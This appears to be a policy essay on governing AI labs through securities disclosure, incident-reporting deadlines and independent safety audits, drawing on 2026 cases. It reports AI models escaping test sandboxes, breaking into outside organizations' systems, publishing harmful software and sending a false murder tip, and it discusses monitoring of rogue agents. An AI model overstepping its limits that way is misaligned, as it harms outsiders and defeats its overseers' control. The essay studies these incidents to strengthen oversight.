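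The first idea could make a lab's filing easier to read by removing pages about risks such as earthquakes. The second is riskier. A widely reported wave of AI-assisted hacking probably affects most companies, but it affects a furniture maker quite differently from a lab whose model the hackers used. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told the SEC that when a risk is common, investors benefit most from learning how a particular company is exposed and what its contingency plans are. By contrast, the US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

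Nasdaq's request matters more for AI safety. Nasdaq asked the SEC to state in its rules that risk factors are only forward-looking, which could reduce lawsuits but could also weaken the reasoning behind the Alphabet and Facebook rulings. If investors must assume that a risk factor reveals nothing about the past, a lab whose models had already broken into outside systems could still write that they "could" do so. The SEC could shorten filings and avoid this problem by asking companies to state whether each major risk has already occurred.

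None of this is law yet. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* lists a proposal on the "rationalization of disclosure practices" for October 2026, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* expected that the proposal might include risk factors. The SEC proposed changes to executive pay disclosure in November, but it does not appear to have issued a risk factor proposal by early December.

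The plan to let companies report less often is further along. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting them replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Quarterly reports, which the SEC has required since 1970, would remain the default. The half-yearly report, Form 10-S, would contain the same material updates to risk factors as a quarterly report, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime for Public Companies*, so companies that switched would also update their risk factors less often.

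Supporters of the SEC's proposal to replace quarterly reports with semiannual ones hope to reduce the burden on public companies. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objects in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that trends would be harder to see because investors would have fewer observations of the same company. Academics at the Wharton business school argued in November, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The change was still a proposal then, but all three sitting commissioners are Republicans, and Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* reported that the SEC seemed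 to have the votes to approve it.

Reporting half-yearly instead of quarterly could make a large difference for a fast-moving lab. Suppose one of its models breaks into a customer's network on August 15, just after the half-yearly report. A large listed company that reports quarterly would have to update its risk factors by about November 9, if the change in risk was material. A company that reports half-yearly could wait for its annual report, due around March 1. By then the lab might have released a new model, and the customer's insurer might have renewed the customer's policy without knowing about the break-in.

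## Reporting safety incidents in time to matter

When certain important events occur, such as a bankruptcy or an auditor's resignation, listed American companies can't wait for the next quarterly report. They have to file a Form 8-K with the SEC, usually within four business days. On July 26, 2023, the SEC added serious hacks to the list of events, under Item 1.05. AI labs have no equivalent for the harm their models do, and the incidents of 2026 are a good guide to what one would have to cover.

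### The SEC's rule for hacked companies

An incident rule has to specify what counts as an incident, who decides, when the reporting deadline starts to run, who must be told and what the company may withhold. Under the SEC's rule, an incident is unauthorized activity on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. It can be "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, so a company can't avoid the rule by treating one long campaign as many trivial thefts. The company has to report an incident only if it is material, and the company decides whether it is.

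The four days run from that decision, not from the hack or its discovery. To stop companies from putting the decision off, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay", as Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains. The public filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but may leave out technical details that would make the problem harder to fix. The company has to file even if it has not yet contained the hack, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out. If it doesn't know the effect, it can say so and amend the filing later. It can delay filing only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

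Suppose the SEC had a similar rule for AI, and a lab discovered on August 20 that its model had broken into a customer's network five days earlier. If the lab concluded on August 31 that the break-in was material, shareholders would know by September 4, instead of in November or the following March.

Microsoft was among the first companies to use the new item. It discovered on January 12, 2024, that Russian state hackers had got into its executives' email, and filed four business days later, though it had not found the hack to be material. Several others did the same, presumably because an unnecessary filing seemed safer than a late one. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for hacks they had judged material and to report the rest under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all, so that investors could more easily tell which hacks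 were serious. AT&T used the exception for national security and public safety. It learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, but announced this only on July 12, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, say the rule seems to have worked, because companies now report hacks faster and in a more comparable form. They give no figures, and they also credit strong enforcement. In October 2024, for example, the SEC fined four technology companies about $7 million in total for misleading accounts of earlier hacks. One of them, Unisys, had described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two intrusions. Five banking trade groups objected to the rule in May 2025 and asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing partly that criminals use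 the threat of disclosure to pressure their victims.

Labs would need a different definition of an incident, because the SEC's covers danger to the company's own systems. If a lab's model breaks into a publicly traded hospital chain's systems, the hospital chain has had a cybersecurity incident under the SEC's definition, but the lab may not have.

### What companies announce about AI

Companies can already report AI failures under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, but they seldom do. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text, and it rated 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Almost all the filings were about commercial matters such as partnerships, licensing deals and financial results, and safety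 rarely came up.

The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies often use 8-Ks to announce deals and the study doesn't compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects, which may be just as positive. The near absence of safety from the filings is more informative, but it is also limited because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period and did not have to file 8-Ks.

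Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to create a new 8-K item for AI incidents, which they define by their effect on the business. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. This definition would suit a bank, but it would miss cases where an AI lab's model harms other people without much effect on the lab's revenue. A lab should also have to report any case in which its model seriously harms outsiders or gets into their systems without permission, whatever the effect on its own business.

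### Mines that had to tell their shareholders

A study of American mines suggests that reporting safety incidents in securities filings is useful even when, as with some AI lab incidents, the information is already online. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of that year's Dodd-Frank financial reform law requiring listed mine owners to include their safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the owner must also file an 8-K within four business days. The federal mine safety regulator had been putting these records online since 2000, typically within a day of each inspection, so the filings repeated information that was already public.

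*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) isolates the effect of showing mine safety records to investors. It compares mines belonging to the 151 companies that had to include the records in their SEC filings with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Suppose inspectors' citations for safety violations fell from 10 to 8 per thousand inspection hours at the first group of mines and from 10 to 9 at the second. The extra fall of one would be the estimated effect of the filings. In the actual data, citations fell by 11% relative to the other mines and injuries by 13%. These improvements came with a fall of about 0.9% in labor productivity.

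The two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 until the law passed, and they had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that the listed companies improved for some other reason, such as public anger after the disaster. Investors also reacted to the filings. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around the 8-Ks, and mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters when companies filed them. Both reactions were stronger when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the regulator's website.

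This is good evidence for putting AI incidents in securities filings even when a lab has already written about them elsewhere. But a lab usually finds its own incidents, so it could improve its record by looking less closely. A mine owner can't do that, because government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations themselves.

### The incidents of 2026

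On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, in which a model tries to break into an imaginary company's network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations because of a mistake in the test setup. One model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful software, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

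In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in records its first search had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the institute's test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in October. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. An Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White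 House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

| Incident | Date | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Break-ins at three organizations | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
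| False murder tip | July 18 | Probably late September | October 7 | October 9 |

Anthropic acted fairly quickly once it found an incident. It started contacting the three organizations after three days, over a weekend, and published its report after six. Most of the delay came before it noticed. The police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and Anthropic had probably known for only the last week or two of that time. Authorities criticized the company for the delay, according to an AFP report relayed by Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the wait much. Labs should therefore report both the date of each incident and the date they found it.

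Quick reports can also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic said the three break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. On September 9, after further experiments, Anthropic took much of that back and concluded that its models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

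An investor who relied on the July explanation would have underestimated the problem, but waiting until September for any news would have been worse. An initial report can give the dates, the number of systems affected, the harm, and whether it has stopped. The lab can explain the cause in an amendment, much as the SEC lets hacked companies add what they learn later.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), does not name the organizations involved. Anthropic said this was partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Neither reason justifies withholding the scale of what happened. A State Department official provided the figure of 20 visa applications.

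### What the state laws would have caught

California's SB 53 requires labs to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state. The first two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

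On the published facts, none of Anthropic's incidents clearly qualifies. There were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage on anything like that scale, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. New York's RAISE Act would probably not have covered them either, because amendments brought its definitions close to California's. The broader version that the legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered the break-ins, because it included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

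| | SEC cybersecurity rule | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Material hacks of the company's own systems | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | Largely the same as in California |
| Deadline | Four business days after the company finds the hack material | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
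| Who receives the report | The public | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | Varies by case | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but how strict it is also depends on when the period starts. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the 72 hours would run from when a developer determines that an incident occurred. If so, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline, as it can under the SEC's rule. Investors also learn little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, so a shareholder might learn that a lab had a critical incident but not which lab.

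The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab at the state laws' $500 million threshold. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue, or up to $15 million for the same lab and $600 million for one with revenue of $20 billion.

### The responses from Washington and Brussels

On October 9, leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who oversee AI policy, said that reporting incidents was "not optional" and that all AI companies must do it immediately. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not define an incident or make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report one. A lab that wants to comply therefore has to guess what counts as an incident, for example whether a false tip in a spam folder does.

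The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Varying the deadlines makes sense because an insurer or a hospital needs to hear about some incidents much sooner than others.

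The European Commission's AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

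Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The labs can argue that they meant to run sealed laboratory tests, and the Commission can reply that a test isn't sealed if it reaches another company's database. Whatever the courts decide, an incident rule for labs should explicitly cover testing, because all four break-ins that Anthropic found happened during its pre-release tests.

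### Employees who know first

The people who run a lab's tests may learn of an incident well before managers decide whether to report it. SB 53 bars labs from punishing certain employees for raising concerns with the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the lab has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the concerns every quarter. OpenAI's directors might have learned from such a briefing in 2023 that a model had not gone through its safety review.

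These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who discovers a break-in must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's legislators cut a whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before passing it, so employees there also depend on general labor law. Unlike SB 53, New York's labor law also covers individual contractors.

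Employees can also report to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties of more than $1 million. An employee may earn an award by reporting that a listed lab's models have broken into outside systems while its filings warn only that they "could".

### Whether reporting discourages looking

Mandatory reporting could give labs a reason not to look for incidents. After the four break-ins, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity, though no law specifically required this. Its disclosures that summer and fall drew criticism from the police, a White House statement about "fraudulent use" of government systems, and questions from Brussels. A lab that had never searched its records might have faced much less scrutiny.

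Suppose a lab suspects that its old records contain signs of a break-in nobody has noticed. Finding the break-in would let it fix the underlying fault, which is worth $30 million to it, but reporting the incident would cost it $50 million in lost sales and legal costs. The lab is therefore $20 million better off not looking, unless someone else might expose the break-in. Suppose exposure would cost an unprepared lab $100 million and has probability q. The expected loss from not looking is then $100 million × q, so the lab should look if q is above 20%. Lawmakers can raise q by protecting whistleblowers and allowing outside inspections. They can also reduce the $50 million by treating labs more leniently when they promptly report what they find themselves.

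Aviation has used leniency in this way for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA has received more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

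The confidential system works alongside mandatory reporting. Its leniency doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Labs could likewise report publicly, by a deadline, any case in which a model harmed outsiders or entered outsiders' systems. They could share near misses, such as an agent that a safeguard stopped in time, through a confidential channel.

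Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation, because an unnamed report could have come from only five or six labs, rather than any of several hundred thousand pilots. The reports would also be a poor substitute for published incident rates, since NASA itself warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. They are mainly useful for telling other companies what to look for, and public reports can do that too. OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to act, which United's warning never did for TWA. Six days after the disclosure, Anthropic was telling organizations that its models had been inside their systems.

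## Having safety claims checked by outsiders

Anthropic found its models' break-ins in its own records, wrote the public reports about them, and later withdrew part of its first explanation. Shareholders don't have to rely on management alone for a company's annual financial statements. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside experts unusually deep access to their safety work. How far an investor can rely on those experts depends on what they examined, who chose and paid them, and who could edit their conclusions.

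People use "audit" for several different jobs. The simplest is testing a model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it measured how long its experts needed to get around a model's safety rules. A test shows how one model behaved under one set of conditions, but not whether the lab keeps its safeguards switched on or whether managers act on the results.

Verifying a lab's claim means checking whether the evidence supports it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that testing the model could not have revealed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that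 had appeared since the model's release.

Auditing a company means checking whether all of it follows a stated standard, including in areas where it has made no public claim. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers companies instead of single models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies might try to keep working on their own without anyone knowing or approving (a "rogue deployment"), and whether they could succeed. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR had no agreed standard to hold them to.

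### The steps of an audit

Suppose a lab states that its monitors caught 70% of the violations its staff planted last quarter, and its insurer wants an outside auditor to check. The auditor and the lab first agree on the scope, which is the list of claims, systems and dates the audit covers. If the scope includes the agents the lab sells but not the more capable ones its researchers use, the auditor may miss much of the danger. Companies have a reason to prefer a narrow scope, so the insurer should read the scope first.

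The auditor also needs a standard for judging the claim, which in this case would define a violation, set rules for choosing the planted cases and state how large an error would be material. To apply it, the auditor needs access to the drill records, the monitoring system and the people who run it. A summary from the lab is not enough, because the lab could have left out the drills that went badly.

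With that access, the auditor can gather evidence that doesn't depend on the lab's honesty, for example by planting 100 violations without telling the monitoring team. If the monitors catch 66, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 100), or 9 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 57% and 75%, which is consistent with the lab's figure of 70%. With only 20 planted violations and 13 caught, the range would be 44% to 86%, which is too wide to contradict most claims the lab might make.

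The auditor then gives an opinion. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the claim is fairly stated, and a qualified opinion means it is fairly stated except for a named problem. If the claim is materially wrong throughout, the opinion is adverse. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide, they issue a disclaimer.

Publication matters because a lab that can suppress a bad opinion will publish only good ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summarized or redacted version to everyone else. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

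Finally, somebody has to follow up on what audits find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them in time. A safety auditor should therefore list each unresolved finding from the previous audit, with its age and the name of the manager responsible for it.

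### How much confidence an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors examine | Confidence | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Limited | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
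| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Greater, though auditors still take some things on trust | A near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | High, but short of ruling out major deception | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same broad range, with methods that can withstand deception | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Research first, with trials later |

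"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice. The highest level, AAL-4, is very hard to reach because the lab controls the computers that the auditor inspects. A dishonest lab could show the auditor a well-behaved model and run a different one in its data center. To rule this out, the auditor would need a reliable way to confirm which model is running on which chips.

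An investor should read the level together with the opinion. A qualified opinion at AAL-2 may be more reassuring than a clean one at AAL-1, because the auditor looked harder and found only one problem. The levels don't show how competent or independent the auditor was. Several of the paper's many co-authors worked at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from demand for such work. Their caution about AAL-3 and AAL-4 makes them more credible, since it amounts to admitting that auditors can't yet provide the most valuable audits.

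### Auditors who depended on their clients in Gujarat

An auditor with excellent access may still write what the client wants. From 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the factories hired and paid the auditors. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for submitting inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The going price was often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that auditors invented some readings.

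*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of real measurements and left a modest profit. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

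Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In response, the plants reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

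Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. So the old problem wasn't just a few bad firms, and stricter certification alone would probably not have solved it. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

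The repeat visits look especially useful for AI. Suppose an auditor would gain $2 million in future fees by flattering a lab, but would lose $15 million of other work if caught. If a second auditor repeats 20% of the tests and always catches a false result, the expected loss from flattering the lab is $3 million, which is more than the gain. If the second auditor repeats only 10%, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million, and flattering the lab becomes profitable.

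This works for claims that a second auditor can measure again, such as the share of planted violations that monitors catch. It is less useful for judgments, such as whether a lab's safeguards are "sufficient", because honest experts may disagree. Random assignment is also harder when few organizations have the necessary skills. But labs could already pay into a common fund and let somebody else choose the auditor.

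### Enron and the "material weakness"

American accounting had a similar conflict of interest on a larger scale. In 2000 the energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. According to an email about the meeting, Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year, and Andersen kept the client. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's deals. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from its work for the company. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

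Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline audit firms. The law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it gave independent directors, instead of managers, the job of hiring auditors. But audited companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress also declined to make companies change audit firms regularly, though three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of the idea.

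The law also made companies report on their internal controls, the routines meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Managers assess these controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or promptly detect a material error, the company has a "material weakness" and must disclose it, even if nobody has found an actual error.

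Investors and lenders seem to act on this label. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife, Daniel Collins and colleagues, 2009) found that the return investors demand for holding a company's shares changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed that the company's controls had become better or worse. A simple valuation divides a company's yearly profit by that return, so a company that earns $100 million every year is worth $1.25 billion at 8% and about $1.11 billion at 9%, or 11% less. *Internal Control Weakness and Bank Loan Contracting* (Jeong-Bon Kim, Byron Song and Liandong Zhang, 2011) found that banks charged companies with weak controls about 0.28 percentage points more interest, which is $2.8 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

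However, companies with weak controls also tend to be riskier in other ways. Maria Ogneva, K. R. Subramanyam and K. Raghunandan found in *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity* (2007) that the difference in required returns disappeared once they accounted for other characteristics. The changes in the 2009 study are harder to explain this way, because they compare the same company before and after. A bigger problem is that companies often disclose weak controls too late. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of poor controls in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012). Only a minority had admitted the weakness while the accounts were wrong.

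Labs could borrow the label "material weakness" for safety controls when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent a serious incident or detect it promptly. Anthropic's monitoring of its hacking tests would probably have qualified in the first half of 2026, since models broke into outside systems in January and April and Anthropic noticed only in July and August. Investors would have learned from the label that the monitoring was faulty, without anyone having to agree on how much damage the break-ins did.

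### Internal auditors

Employees of the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered the accounting fraud there, which helped push the 2002 law through Congress. Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls. Her team found that WorldCom had inflated its profit by recording everyday costs as investments. The finance chief asked her to postpone the work, but she went to the board's audit committee, and in June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. Arthur Andersen, which was also WorldCom's outside auditor, had missed the fraud.

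Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that labs should have internal auditors who are independent of senior managers and report directly to the board. At OpenAI in 2023, such auditors could have checked whether the release of GPT-4 in India had skipped the safety review, and the directors would not have had to piece together an answer from screenshots.

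Internal auditors can also check controls every week, while outside auditors might examine them once a year. But the company pays its internal auditors' salaries, and shareholders seldom see their reports, so their work can supplement an outside audit but not replace it. The outside auditor should read the internal auditors' findings, repeat some of their tests and tell investors if managers have ignored the findings.

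### METR's team at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team members are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a lab. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows that information to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

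Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

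The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, gives more of the terms. METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR may state publicly what access it got and whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which lets readers distinguish a report with harmless gaps from one that has lost its main evidence.

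On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

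Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment began in August, before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion and have to trust METR.

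Even so, METR's access revealed something that readers of Anthropic's public documents would have missed. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Under Anthropic's framework, a doubling of progress is a warning sign. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "About two" would have been more informative than the public statement, though that statement wasn't false.

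METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The possible crossing matters more to an investor than the agreement about risk, because it concerns what Anthropic may have to do next.

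*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the team moved in, argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a shared research center with some of them. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it for money or operations, but it doesn't exclude evaluators with friends at the company.

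Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal powers and METR has only a contract. If Anthropic declined to renew it, METR could do little except announce the fact. METR has still managed to get useful information to the public, but a check that depends on the lab's consent is weakest when the lab is in trouble. The criticism of METR's independence is less persuasive since November, when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a sensitive point.

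### Accenture, SecureBio and OpenAI's assessors

SecureBio, a research organization that works on biological threats, checks a narrower subject for Anthropic. In July 2026 it published a trial review of the chemical and biological section of the February risk report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was very low but not negligible for known weapons, and low but much less certain for new ones. Anthropic reportedly had the right to veto or redact the review, so the review gives less assurance than one SecureBio could have published over Anthropic's objections.

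The consulting company Accenture has the broadest commercial role. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks a pooled fund or governments should pay for evaluators in the long run. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it could lose sales if it published a damning assessment. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict when it audited Enron and sold it other services. Accenture may still find faults that Anthropic can fix, but investors should give its public assurances less weight than METR's.

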